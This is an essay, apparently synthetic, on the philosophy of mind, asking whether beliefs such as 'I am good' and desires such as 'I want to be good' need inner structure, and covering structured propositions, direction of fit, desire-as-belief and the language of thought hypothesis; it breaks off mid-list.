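# Are beliefs about oneself built from parts? Propositional attitudes, "I am good" and "I want to be good"

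## Beliefs, propositions and three kinds of relation

The thoughts "I am good" and "I want to be good" both connect a person with goodness, but they are different states of mind. Someone who thinks she is good may be quite content with herself, while someone who wants to be good often believes she falls short. Remue, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *To Be or Want to Be*, took the two statements to express actual self-esteem (how good one takes oneself to be) and ideal self-esteem (how good one wants to be). In their view, a mere association in the mind between "self" and "good" doesn't capture this difference, because an association carries no information about how the two concepts relate.

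A more general question, in the philosophy of mind as much as in psychology, is whether a mind must store a relation, such as being or wanting to be, to distinguish "I am good" from "I want to be good". The two thoughts might instead differ in some other way, with no inner part that corresponds to "am" or "want to be". Experiments can answer part of this question, but the answer also depends on what a belief is and on what "relation" means. The word has three meanings in the debate, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

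### Content, vehicle and association

Suppose that a woman called Ruth believes that she is good. What she believes is a *proposition*, here the proposition that Ruth is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the sharable objects of people's attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Ruth's brother can believe the same proposition about her, and so can a German friend who speaks no English. (If the brother thinks "I am good", he uses Ruth's words for a different proposition, one about him. What that does to the idea of a belief about oneself is a problem of its own.)

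A *propositional attitude* is the state of taking some stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a sentence. For example, Ruth believes that she is good, her brother doubts that she is, and her mother hopes that she is. The attitude is the kind of state, and the *content* is what the person believes, doubts or hopes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that philosophers commonly sort attitudes by "direction of fit". A belief should conform to the world, so Ruth's belief is false if she is not good. If she wants to be good and is not, her desire is unsatisfied rather than false, because the world should conform to a desire. "I am good" and "I want to be good" can therefore be read as expressing two attitudes with the same content.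 One can also take "I want to be good" as the report of a belief about a desire, or as a different relation between the same two concepts.

The *vehicle* of Ruth's belief is the physical or computational state that carries its content, presumably a state of her brain. The brain state has a location and began at some time, while the content has truth conditions. The content can involve goodness without the brain state being good. Likewise, if the proposition that Ruth is good has parts, it does not follow that her brain state has them too. Much confusion comes from using "proposition" for both vehicle and content. When Remue and colleagues write about propositional knowledge in memory, they mean something inside the person, whereas Frege placed propositions outside every mind. In this report, "proposition" refers to what the vehicle means, and memory holds the vehicle itself.

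A sentence or mental state is *compositional* if the meanings of its parts, and the way they are combined, fix the meaning of the whole. "Ruth is good" is compositional, so anyone who knows the words can work out the new meaning when "tired" replaces "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on propositions notes that it does not strictly follow that the meaning itself has parts. For example, 7, 5 and the operation of addition fix the sum, 12, but 12 does not contain a 7, and nobody can recover from 12 alone which numbers were added. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly say in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that mental icons, which are picture-like representations, can be compositional without having constituent structure.

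*Binding* means recording which part goes with which. Suppose Ruth thinks that she is good and that her brother is lazy. The thought that she is lazy and he is good uses the same four concepts, so she needs binding to keep the two thoughts distinct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* defines an *association* as a causal link between mental states. If someone associates salt with pepper, thinking of salt makes her think of pepper, with no mental step in between, and other things being equal the link works in both directions. So if Ruth associates herself with goodness, thinking of herself tends to bring goodness to mind. This link between her thoughts is not yet the thought that she is good, just as a link between "green" and "toucan" is not yet the thought that some toucan is green. Ruth might have the link because she considers herself good, or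 because she worries that she is not.

### Three relations under one word

When Ruth believes that she is good, she stands in a relation to a proposition, called the attitude relation. The proposition concerns a second relation, predication, which is Ruth's having the property of goodness. Her brain may also contain a part that stands for her, a part that stands for goodness, and something that joins them. This third relation, binding, holds between parts of the belief's vehicle, the brain state that carries its content. Showing that belief is relational in one of these ways shows nothing about the other two.

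The attitude relation owes its place in modern philosophy to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who worked it out in the decades around 1900. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their account the Classical View: attitudes are psychological relations between subjects and propositions. Everyday inferences support it. If Ruth believes that she is good, and her brother believes that she is good, then there is something that they both believe. Write B for believing, r for Ruth, b for her brother and p for the proposition:

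B(r, p) and B(b, p); therefore there is an x such that B(r, x) and B(b, x).

The step is valid if "believes" stands for a two-place relation and "that Ruth is good" refers to an object that fills one of those places.

Russell himself gave up this view. By 1910 he doubted that the world contains false propositions for people to believe, and in 1912 he proposed that a judgment relates the thinker directly to several things at once. When Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, he stands in a relation to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio, and no proposition is involved. A later worry about language, usually credited to Arthur Prior, is that Cardinal Bellarmine could fear that the earth moves without fearing any proposition, which is odd if the proposition is the object of his fear.

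Most philosophers have kept the attitude relation despite these doubts. In *An Alleged Analogy Between Numbers and Propositions*, Crane calls it a commonplace of the philosophy of mind and points out that it does not depend on any specific theory of propositions. One can hold that Ruth stands in a relation to a proposition without saying what sort of thing the proposition is.

### Propositions with parts and without

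*Why The Traditional Conceptions of Propositions Can’t be Correct* (2023) distinguishes two leading traditional conceptions of propositions. One comes from Frege and Russell, who noticed that sentences are complex, built from meaningful parts, and took propositions to be complex too. The other, more recent, builds propositions out of possible worlds.

A structured proposition is an ordered complex of things such as objects and properties. Its parts are, for the most part, the meanings of the words in a sentence that expresses it, and their arrangement resembles the arrangement of the sentence. Jeffrey King, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), sets out the notation that Scott Soames and Nathan Salmon use. In that notation the proposition that Ruth is good is

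⟨⟨r⟩, G⟩,

where r is Ruth herself and G is the property of being good. It is true in a given circumstance if and only if Ruth is among the things that have G there. Order matters once a relation has two places. "Jason loves Patti" and "Patti loves Jason" have the same constituents, so only the arrangement distinguishes ⟨⟨j, p⟩, L⟩ from ⟨⟨p, j⟩, L⟩. Suppose now that wanting, W, is a relation between a person and a proposition. The same notation then yields

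⟨⟨r, ⟨⟨r⟩, G⟩⟩, W⟩

for "Ruth wants to be good", and the whole proposition that Ruth is good turns up inside it as a part.

Defenders of structured propositions disagree about what the parts are. Frege took them to be senses, which are ways a thinker is presented with things. Russell took them to be the things themselves, and told Frege in a letter that Mont Blanc, "in spite of all its snowfields", is a component of the proposition about its height. They also disagree about what holds the parts together. A proposition needs something to unite its parts, because a mere list of Ruth and goodness is neither true nor false. Frege held that some senses are "unsaturated", meaning that they have a gap which another sense fills. Russell held that the relation in a proposition actually relates the other parts. But then the proposition that A differs from B seems to exist only when A does differ from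 B, so it could never be false.

Some recent writers try to explain what binds a proposition's parts together by looking at what thinkers do. Soames identifies the proposition that an object is red with a type of mental event or act, predicating redness of the object. He thinks a person can do this without believing that the object is red; to believe it, she must also do something like endorse the predication. Peter Hanks disagrees, holding that predication itself involves commitment. On his account, asserting that a politician is a demagogue, asking whether he is one and ordering him to be one combine the same man and the same property in three different ways, with no neutral content common to all three. Hanks is concerned with judgments, questions and commands, not with desires as such. But if he is right, the division of a state of mind into attitude and content is less secure than the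 form "S A that P" makes it look.

On the other conception, propositions have no constituents. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. The proposition that Ruth is good is the set of all possible worlds in which she is good or, equivalently, the function that assigns "true" to those worlds and "false" to the rest. Neither Ruth nor goodness is a part of this set, and they can't be recovered from it as they can from ⟨⟨r⟩, G⟩. On this view, all sentences that are true in every world express the same proposition, which critics find intolerable and defenders try to explain away. Robert Stalnaker (1984), who does not take propositions to be structured objects, recommends a "pragmatic" rather than a "linguistic" approach to mental representation in general.

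This account is coarse, but it can distinguish "Ruth is good" from "Ruth wants to be good". In some worlds she is good without ever having wanted to be, and in others she wants to be good and fails, so the two statements correspond to different sets of worlds. Their difference in content is therefore not, by itself, evidence that contents have parts.

### Minds without inner parts

Binding concerns vehicles, and the central figure on vehicles is Jerry Fodor, who restated the Classical View in terms of representations in the head. In 1987 he proposed that a person has an attitude towards a proposition if and only if she stands in a suitable computational relation to a mental representation that means that proposition. This replaces Frege and Russell's single relation with two. Ruth stands in a relation to a representation in her brain, and that representation means a proposition. The formula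 does not require the representation to have parts, but Fodor believed on other grounds that it has parts and takes the form of a sentence. This claim is the language of thought hypothesis, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025) classifies as a thesis about the structure of mental representations. Other philosophers accept inner representations but deny that they are sentences.

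The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes an organism whose mind has representations but no binding. The organism has two detectors. One has the function of entering a state, alpha, when P is true. The other has the function of entering a state, beta, when P and Q are both true. Beta does not contain alpha, and the two states have nothing important in common apart from what they indicate about the outside world.

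Ruth's mind could conceivably work like this throughout, with alpha for the belief that she is good and beta for the belief that she wants to be good. She would then stand in the attitude relation to both propositions, which could have as much structure as Russell gave them. But no part of alpha would stand for Ruth or for goodness, so there would be nothing to bind. If this is coherent, one can accept the attitude relation and deny binding without contradiction.

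A nurse who records that Ruth weighs 60 kilograms relates her to a number. The number 60 has 2, 3 and 5 as factors, but these don't correspond to parts of Ruth. *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) describes a proposal made by Churchland, Davidson, Dennett and others, beginning in the late 1970s and early 1980s, that "believes that it's sunny outside" is a predicate like those for mass, length and temperature. On this view, propositions would index people's states of mind much as numbers index their weights, and the structure of a proposition would be a poor guide to the structure of the state.

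So a mind can keep "I am good" and "I want to be good" apart by having two different states, without storing a relation. To argue that human minds do store one, people need evidence beyond the difference between the two thoughts, such as the inferences people draw from them or the other thoughts that anyone who can think them can also think. Defenders of structured belief hold that Ruth's thoughts are made of reusable inner parts, and that how her mind joins them distinguishes being good from wanting to be. Associationists hold that concepts and the links among them suffice, provided the network around "self" and "good" is rich enough to distinguish the two cases. Those who deny that beliefs need a matching inner structure hold that Ruth believes she is good because of what she tends to do, think and feel, however her brain produces these tendencies.

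## What separates "I am good" from "I want to be good"

The three main analyses of the difference between Ruth's thoughts "I am good" and "I want to be good" put the wanting in different places. As before, r is Ruth, p is the proposition that she is good, and B stands for believing. D stands for desiring.

- Two attitudes: B(r, p) and D(r, p)
- Two beliefs: B(r, p) and B(r, D(r, p))
- Two labels: self —is→ good and self —wants to be→ good

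In the two-attitudes analysis, Ruth believes one thing and desires the same thing. In the two-beliefs analysis, she believes that she is good and also believes something about her own desires, namely that she wants to be good. In the two-labels analysis, her mind links the concepts "self" and "good" twice, and each link carries a tag for the relation, as in some theories of memory. (All three take it for granted that the person who is to be good is Ruth herself, although the phrase "to be good" has no spoken subject.)

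Remue and colleagues draw on two of these analyses when they explain why they think associations are not enough. They call actual and ideal self-esteem beliefs, which suggests two beliefs. They also describe both as relating the self to good or bad, but in different ways, which is closer to two labels.

### Three people who want, or think they want

Suppose that Ruth wants to be good but hasn't noticed. She loses sleep over a sharp remark and goes out of her way to be fair, yet she would say that being good doesn't interest her. Her brother knows that it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that other people are sometimes better placed to recognise our attitudes than we are, especially when recognising them would embarrass or pain us. In the notation, D(r, p) holds and B(r, D(r, p)) does not. An account that mentions only Ruth's beliefs about herself leaves out her desire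 to be good.

Her colleague Martin is the reverse case. He sincerely believes that he wants to be good, because his parents always told him so, but opportunities to be kind or honest never move him, and learning that he has behaved badly doesn't trouble him. He has the belief without the desire, so his belief is false. It couldn't be false if wanting to be good were just believing that one wants to be. So the two-beliefs analysis can't replace the two-attitudes analysis, because whether a belief about a desire is true depends on whether the person has that desire.

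Ruth's mother believes that she is good and also wants to be good. A plain association between "self" and "good" can't record these as two separate facts about her, but all three analyses can. The analyses differ in how easily she could work out that she has what she wants. If she believes p and desires p, she only has to notice that the proposition is the same. With two labels, she also needs to know that an "is" link to "good" satisfies a "wants to be" link to "good".

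Whether the labels give the right result for Ruth and Martin depends on what the links do, because a link labeled as a desire is one only if the rest of the mind treats it as one. If the link marked "wants to be" guides conduct, Ruth has it and Martin doesn't, but the reverse is true if it only stores what people would report about themselves.

This matters for any study that asks people whether "I want to be good" is true of them. People answer by judging their own desires, and Martin would answer "true" without hesitation. Such a study directly measures what people believe they want, and it measures what they actually want only as far as those beliefs are accurate.

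### Direction of fit

If believing and desiring can have the same content, something else has to distinguish them. The usual answer is direction of fit, for which philosophers commonly cite Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagined a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose both say "butter", but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, so it would be absurd for him to correct it by crossing out "butter".

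A belief is supposed to match the world, like the detective's list, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, like the shopper's. Searle's work made familiar the terms "mind-to-world" and "world-to-mind" for these two directions of fit. If Ruth finds convincing evidence that she is not good, she will tend to give up the belief that she is. Her desire to be good will tend to survive the evidence and give her a reason to change. Many philosophers add that belief is subject to a norm of truth, which says that one ought not to believe what is false, and that a state not governed by this norm at all would not be a belief.

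On this account, the two states are about the same thing but differ in what they do and in the standards that apply to them, like the shopper's and the detective's lists, which contain the same words. Philosophers often imagine the same inner sentence in a "belief box" or a "desire box". Similarly, "The door is shut" and "Shut the door!" concern the same state of affairs, and the command does not mention wanting.

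So the difference between "I am good" and "I want to be good" does not prove that a relation, being or wanting to be, is part of what the person believes. Ruth could want to be good without having any concept of wanting. Anyone who claims that the relation is part of the content has to show either that the person represents herself as wanting, as the two-beliefs analysis requires, or that her memory contains tagged links.

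Direction of fit can't explain how "I want to be good" differs from "I wish I were good", because wishing and hoping have the same direction of fit as wanting. It also doesn't explain the strength of desires. A person can want to lose weight and want ice cream more, and which desire they act on depends on how strong each one is.

### Wanting as believing good

Some philosophers have tried to explain desire in terms of belief. Plato, Aristotle and Kant all held versions of the view that people desire what they perceive or believe to be good. A stronger view is that desiring something is the same thing as believing that it would be good. Ruth's desire to be good would then be her belief that it would be good if she were good. "Good" has two senses here, one for outcomes and one for people. A burglar might think it would be bad if he became a good man, because he would lose his income. The two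 thoughts would again differ in content, but in a way that none of the three analyses describes, because the second would be a belief about what is good rather than about wanting.

People who follow David Hume in separating belief from desire reject this. They may point out that a tired and miserable person can believe that it would be good to get up and still have no desire to. David Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988) uses decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to argue that a quantitative version of the view leads to contradiction.

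Let A be any proposition and A° the proposition that A is good. Write C for credence, the confidence a person has in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1, and V for how much she values a proposition's being true. The thesis Lewis attacked is that, for any rational person,

V(A) = C(A°).

So if Ruth is 70 per cent confident that it would be good for her to be good, she desires it to degree 0.7.

Suppose now that Ruth learns that A is true. The usual rule for changing one's credences, which *Desire Beyond Belief* describes as the favoured one among Bayesians, is conditionalization: her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given what she has learned. Her new credence in A° is therefore C(A°|A), and by the thesis this is also how much she now values A. Lewis further assumed a principle called Invariance, according to which learning that A is true does not change how much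 she values A. Her new value for A must then equal her old one, which was C(A°). So

C(A°|A) = C(A°).

This equation means that whether A is true never gives her any evidence about whether A is good. The thesis is meant to hold for every rational person at every time, so the equation has to hold whatever she learns next, but it can fail. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in A and 1/2 in A°, and treats them as independent, so each of the four possible combinations has a credence of 1/4. If she then learns only that at least one of the two propositions is true, three combinations remain, with a credence of 1/3 each. Her credence in A° has risen to 2/3, but her credence in A° given A is still 1/2.

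The weak point in Lewis's proof is Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that it is inconsistent with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. In that theory, which originated with Richard Jeffrey, a proposition's value is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be, and someone who already knows that A is true would get no news from hearing it again. Campbell, in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also argues that the proof is unsound, because it needs an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false.

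The simple thesis still faces a problem, though. Even without Invariance, *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* refutes every version on which a thing is either good or not, with no degrees in between. Goodness does come in degrees, and Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their expected goodness. On this proposal, if Ruth thinks it equally likely that her becoming good would be worth 10 units or 2, she should desire it to degree 6. The proposal is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept it, because a desire can match a person's expectations about goodness without being one of her beliefs. The dispute therefore doesn't require anyone to give up the idea that belief and desire are two attitudes, although Lewis's proof is not a safe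 reason for holding it.

### Whether wanting implies lacking

Invariance is about what happens to a desire when a person learns that she has what she wants. Plato raised a related question in the *Symposium*, where Socrates persuades the poet Agathon that whoever desires something must lack it. Socrates argues that a strong man would not want to be strong, nor a healthy man to be healthy. He then considers the objection that healthy people do say they want to be healthy. He replies that they mean they want to stay healthy in the future, and nobody yet has future health.

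If Socrates is right, Ruth's mother, who thinks she is good and also wants to be, does not have two attitudes to one proposition. She believes that she is good now and desires that she be good later:

B(m, good now) and D(m, good later).

Her two thoughts would then differ partly in content, but the extra part would be a time, not a relation of wanting. Remue and colleagues seem to assume something similar when they describe ideal self-esteem as reflecting beliefs about a desired future self.

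Socrates may be wrong that people desire only what they lack. A happily married woman may want to be married to her husband now, not only next year, and she would show this desire by refusing to swap her life for another. On the direction-of-fit account, a person can desire something that is already true.

Linguists commonly define "want" by comparing the possibilities that a person's beliefs leave open. On this definition, Ruth wants to be good if she prefers the possibilities in which she is good to those in which she is not. But if she is certain that she is good, her beliefs leave open no possibility in which she isn't, so there is nothing to compare. Someone who accepts this definition has to either widen the set of possibilities in such cases or deny that Ruth wants to be good.

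The way people understand the word "want" suggests a weaker link between wanting and lacking than the one Socrates defends. According to Harner and Khemlani (2022), in *Reasoning About Want*, people who hear that someone wants something to be the case assume by default that it is not. If they hear that Lee wants to be in love, they conclude that he isn't. On further thought, they may conclude more cautiously that Lee believes he is not in love but doesn't know for certain. Harner and Khemlani report seven experiments that support the theory's main predictions. Further information can override a default assumption, so "She is good, and she wants to be" need not be a contradiction. But these experiments test how people interpret and reason from sentences, so they can't establish whether a desire itself disappears once the person has what she wanted.

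If wanting strictly implies lacking, nobody can consistently agree to both "I am good" and "I want to be good" unless the statements concern different times or different degrees of goodness. If wanting implies lacking only by default, a person can consistently agree to both, but she may hesitate over the second because it suggests that she falls short. A person who rejects "I want to be good" might not care about goodness, or she might think she is already good, and her answer alone doesn't show which.

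### Attributing wants and thoughts to other people

The thoughts "Ruth believes that she is good" and "Ruth wants to be good" may be built differently, even though B(r, p) and D(r, p) have the same shape in the notation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, September 2026) gives a reason to think so. It suggests that a person's theory of mind, which is whatever they use to reason about other people's mental states, resembles a small programming language. It uses a real language called memo as its model of an adult's theory of mind. A program in memo describes a social situation with statements such as *chooses*, *knows*, *wants* and *thinks*.

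The statement *thinks* is special because it can contain other statements, including further *thinks* statements. To represent that Zoe thinks Ali has gone to a cheap bar, the program includes a small model of Ali inside Zoe's thoughts. That model can differ from what Ali really does, so *thinks* can represent false beliefs. *Knows* is simpler, since it gives an agent access to a fact that the program already contains. *Wants* works out possible future states by looking ahead in the program, so the programmer doesn't have to write out a second version of the world for it either.

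Chandra and colleagues then remove *thinks* and *observes*, the latter of which updates an agent's beliefs on new evidence. They suggest that the remaining language, "memo-junior", is closer to the theory of mind of a three-year-old. In a well-known test, an experimenter shows a child that a candy box contains a pencil, then asks what a friend waiting outside will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds typically answer "a pencil". In memo, one can write that the friend thinks the box contains candy, and the model correctly predicts that the friend will expect candy. In memo-junior, the closest one can get is to let the friend know what is really in the box, so the model incorrectly predicts that the friend will expect a pencil.

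The model also fits the finding that children reason about other people's desires earlier than about their beliefs. Toddlers who preferred crackers still gave broccoli to an adult who had shown delight at broccoli and disgust at crackers. Memo-junior can represent this without *thinks*. Philosophers have found the order puzzling, because a desire, like a false belief, can be about something that is not the case. On the memo account, an adult's language represents desires and beliefs differently, and only beliefs need a statement inside a statement.

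Some psychologists dispute this finding. They hold that children come to really understand desires and beliefs together, at around four, because both require seeing things from someone else's point of view. On their account, the broccoli result doesn't show an earlier grasp of desires, since a toddler might simply think that broccoli is good for adults, as rotten meat is good for hyenas. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, therefore tested "wicked" desires, such as a desire to hurt someone, which make sense only from the point of view of the person who has them. They asked children directly what the character wanted, because earlier studies had asked how the character would feel, which takes an extra step. The children did better with these desires than with false beliefs,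 and found wicked desires no harder than neutral ones. Their scores on desires and beliefs were also uncorrelated, which is evidence against a single underlying ability. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* (2018) reports that three-year-olds understand sentences with "want" even when the desire conflicts with reality or with their own wishes.

This favours the view that desires come first, but there are other explanations of why they do. Steglich-Petersen and Michael argue that a child can explain much behaviour with the concept of desire alone, whereas the concept of belief is of little use without it. deAlwis (2025), in *Factive Mentalizing and the Attribution of Desire*, points out that attributing desires already seems to require representing situations that differ from reality, so this requirement can't be what makes beliefs hard to attribute. His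 own explanation, which he calls the efficient recovery account in *Desire, Decoupling, and Factive Mentalizing*, is that desires are easier to infer from what people do. The objection applies only in part to Memo, because its *wants* can represent non-actual states, though without an embedded statement. But we can't tell from the developmental order alone whether the difference lies in syntax or in how much inference is needed.

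Some of the other support for the model is weak. Chandra and colleagues note that *knows* occurs 87 times in the 24 models published with memo's documentation and *thinks* only 43 times, which fits the idea that knowledge is the more basic notion, but these counts only describe how researchers write programs. In the memo-junior example, they also assume that three-year-olds fail the candy-box test because they can't represent false beliefs, which psychologists still dispute. Their proposal is modest, since they present memo as one representative of a class of hypotheses and not as the best one.

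More importantly for Ruth, the model concerns how people attribute mental states to others. A three-year-old who can't represent a friend's false belief still has beliefs, and can believe that she herself is good. The thought "I am good" is about Ruth's goodness and doesn't attribute a belief to anyone. On the two-beliefs analysis, "I want to be good" attributes a desire, but if people use the same inner language for themselves as for others, they could attribute that desire without embedding the statement "I am good". Ruth would then represent herself as wanting to be good, but B(r, D(r, p)) would give her thought more structure than it has.

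## The case for structure: beliefs as sentences in a language of thought

According to the language of thought hypothesis, Ruth believes that she is good because her brain contains a sentence that means that she is good and functions as a belief. The sentence is in an inner language, not English. Philosophers call this language Mentalese and often write its words in capitals, so Ruth's belief might be GOOD(SELF), where SELF stands for Ruth and GOOD for goodness. William of Ockham worked out a version of this view in the fourteenth century. Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and the standard arguments for it are largely his.

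### Sentences in boxes

In Fodor's theory, whether a thinker believes a proposition or wants it to be true depends on the role her inner sentence for it plays. A sentence with the belief role serves as a premise in her reasoning and guides her towards what she wants, while one with the desire role sets a goal. Philosophers, following Stephen Schiffer, say that the first sentence is in her "belief box" and the second in her "desire box". The boxes are shorthand for these roles and need not be places in the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, each type of attitude has its own psychological relation.

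Both the two-attitudes and the two-beliefs analysis of Ruth's thoughts are easy to write in these terms:

- Two attitudes: GOOD(SELF) in the belief box, and GOOD(SELF) in the desire box
- Two beliefs: GOOD(SELF) in the belief box, and WANT(SELF, GOOD(SELF)) in the belief box

The two-attitudes analysis needs nothing extra, because any theory of the mind has to distinguish believing from wanting, and the same sentence can be used for both. The two-beliefs analysis also needs the word WANT and a rule that allows one sentence to be part of another.

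But the two-attitudes analysis would work equally well if Ruth's brain had a single unstructured symbol, like a flag, that meant she was good, since the flag could be in either box. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, says a language of thought explains the "promiscuity" of attitudes, the fact that people can take different attitudes to the same thought. Flags in boxes would explain this too, so the case for parts needs other evidence.

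Fodor thought that the sentence has parts. On his view, if Ruth intends to apologise and to pay for the damage, part of the sentence in her intention box is the sentence that would be there if she intended only to apologise.

Fodor did not think that every belief has its own inner sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which most people believe without ever having considered it. Fodor limited his claim to attitudes that cause something, such as a further thought or an action. (He also held that a mind doesn't need a sentence for every rule it follows, which was his answer to Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program.) Someone quietly confident of her own decency may never have thought "I am good", in which case Fodor's theory doesn't require her to have that sentence.

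### Four arguments for parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the later arguments for the hypothesis as inferences to the best explanation. They begin with something that people can do and claim that inner sentences explain it best. The argument from *productivity* begins with the number of thoughts that a person can have:

1. Ruth can, in principle, think indefinitely many different thoughts.
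2. Her brain is finite, so it can't hold a separate ready-made state for each of them.
3. A finite stock of inner words would be enough, if the rules for combining them also applied to the results.
4. No other explanation is as good.
5. So Ruth's thoughts are probably combinations of reusable parts.

Ruth can think that she wants to be good, that she wants to want to be good, and that her mother believes that she wants to want to be good. But after a few more steps she will get confused, and nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts. A critic can therefore call an unlimited ability to form such thoughts an idealisation and deny that it needs explaining.

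The argument from *systematicity* doesn't depend on infinity. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe systematicity in language as a lawful relationship between abilities: any speaker who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) argued from the same pattern in thought, partly to show that neural networks could not be systematic without copying symbolic machines. Applied to Ruth, the argument is as follows:

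1. If Ruth can think that she trusts her brother, she can also think that her brother trusts her.
2. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, whatever enables her to think one enables her to think the other.
3. If they were two unrelated states, it would be a coincidence that people who can have one can have the other.
4. So the thoughts probably consist of the same parts.

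The explanation also predicts which abilities can occur separately. Someone who can think that she trusts her brother might still be unable to think that 56 + 138 = 194, because the two thoughts have different parts.

Ruth can think many thoughts with only a few parts if she can combine them. Three subjects (Ruth, her brother and her mother), three relations ("is", "wants to be" and "pretends to be") and four properties (good, honest, generous and brave) combine into 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 thoughts, such as "My mother pretends to be brave". A mind that builds these thoughts needs 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 parts and a rule for combining them, whereas a mind whose thoughts have no parts needs 36 separate states. If Ruth then learns what it is to be patient, the first kind of mind can have 45 thoughts by adding one part, but the second has to acquire nine new states, one for each pairing of a subject with a relation.

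Structured beliefs don't necessarily take up less memory. If Ruth believes 20 of the 36 things, she has to store 20 beliefs whether or not they have parts. Numbering the thoughts from 1 to 36 would take six binary digits per thought, and spelling out the parts also takes six, two each for the subject, the relation and the property. But spelling them out gives all nine thoughts about honesty the same two digits for the property, so she can apply something she learns about honesty to all of them at once. With arbitrary numbers, she would have to apply it to each thought separately.

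Gareth Evans proposed a stronger principle, the *generality constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It concerns what having a thought requires:

1. To think that a is F, a person has to use her idea of a and her idea of being F.
2. Whoever has an idea of a can combine it with any other property she can conceive of, and whoever has an idea of being F can apply it to any other thing she can think about.
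3. So nobody can think that a is F unless she can also think that a is G and that b is F, provided that she has the ideas of G and b.

A small child might glow when her parents praise her but be unable to think that her brother might be good too. By Evans's standard, she does not yet think "I am good". But the constraint alone doesn't establish that there is a Mentalese. Evans explained the structure of thoughts in terms of the thinker's abilities and avoided committing himself to inner symbols. An argument from abilities to symbols also needs the premise that each ability depends on a single brain state that occurs whenever the person uses the ability. That premise is empirical, and the constraint gives no evidence for it.

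The last argument concerns reasoning, and it is the one that ties structure most closely to what thoughts do:

1. Anyone who can get from "p and q" to p can take the same step from any other "and" thought.
2. A single operation that detaches one half of any "and" sentence would explain why.
3. Such an operation can detach a half only if the halves are parts of the inner state.
4. So inner states that stand for "and" thoughts probably have those parts.

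If Ruth believes that she is both good and tired, she can conclude that she is good, and the same operation works when the belief is about her brother. Fodor thought that this also explained how a physical thing can be rational. A machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can still get from true premises to true conclusions if its rules are well chosen. Some philosophers object that meaning then has no effect on what people do. If Ruth sets off for the grocery store because she intends to go there, it should matter that her intention is about the grocery store and not the post office. These philosophers may prefer to say that mental operations respond to meanings as well as shapes. The argument for parts works on either view, because the operation still needs a part of the belief that it can detach.

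### From wanting to be good to an intention

The benefits of structure are clearest when a belief and a desire have to work together. Suppose that Ruth wants to be good and believes that good people keep their promises:

1. Desire: GOOD(SELF).
2. Belief: for anyone at all, if that person is good, that person keeps promises.
3. Belief, from 2: if I am good, I keep my promises. In other words, I am not good unless I keep my promises.
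4. Belief: I can keep my promises.
5. Intention, from 1, 3 and 4: I will keep my promises.

Line 3 follows from line 2 by logic, but line 5 relies instead on a generalisation that Fodor found in everyday psychology, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The generalisation is that if someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, she tries to bring about Q. Here P is Ruth's being good and Q is her keeping her promises.

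If GOOD(SELF) moves from Ruth's desire box to her belief box and nothing else changes, she infers that she keeps her promises, which is a belief about what she is like, not an intention to act. If she also remembers breaking a promise last week, her beliefs contradict each other, and she has to give up either her good opinion of herself or her principle that good people keep their promises. The same memory doesn't contradict a desire to be good, and may strengthen her intention to keep her promises.

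The inference works because its lines share symbols. GOOD appears in both the desire and the general belief, and SELF appears in both line 1 and line 3. A brain that used an unstructured flag for "I am good" could also link the flag in the desire box to the intention to keep promises. But it would need another link for telling the truth and another for returning what one borrows, and learning a new principle about good people would not create one.

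Line 2 is stricter than what most people mean by "good people keep promises", which allows for exceptions. If line 2 only meant that good people usually keep promises, line 3 wouldn't follow, and Ruth would have a weaker reason to keep hers. Keeping promises also doesn't make her good, since line 2 makes it necessary for being good but not sufficient. And a stronger desire, perhaps to stay in bed, can still lead her to break a promise.

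### Six properties and two experiments

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the hypothesis without relying much on productivity or systematicity. They think both were good arguments, but well-trodden ones, and they accept that other formats, such as maps, can also combine parts into meaningful wholes. They look for evidence where thinking seems least like language: in vision, in infants and animals, and in quick judgments. They use six properties to recognise a language of thought:

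- Discrete constituents: one part can go while the others stay. A person can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep the rest, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same region shows both the colour and the shape.
- Role-filler independence: John is the same John in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate-argument structure: the state applies a predicate to something, and the result is true or false. This structure has to be in the vehicle. A single node in a simple network could mean that John smokes without having any.
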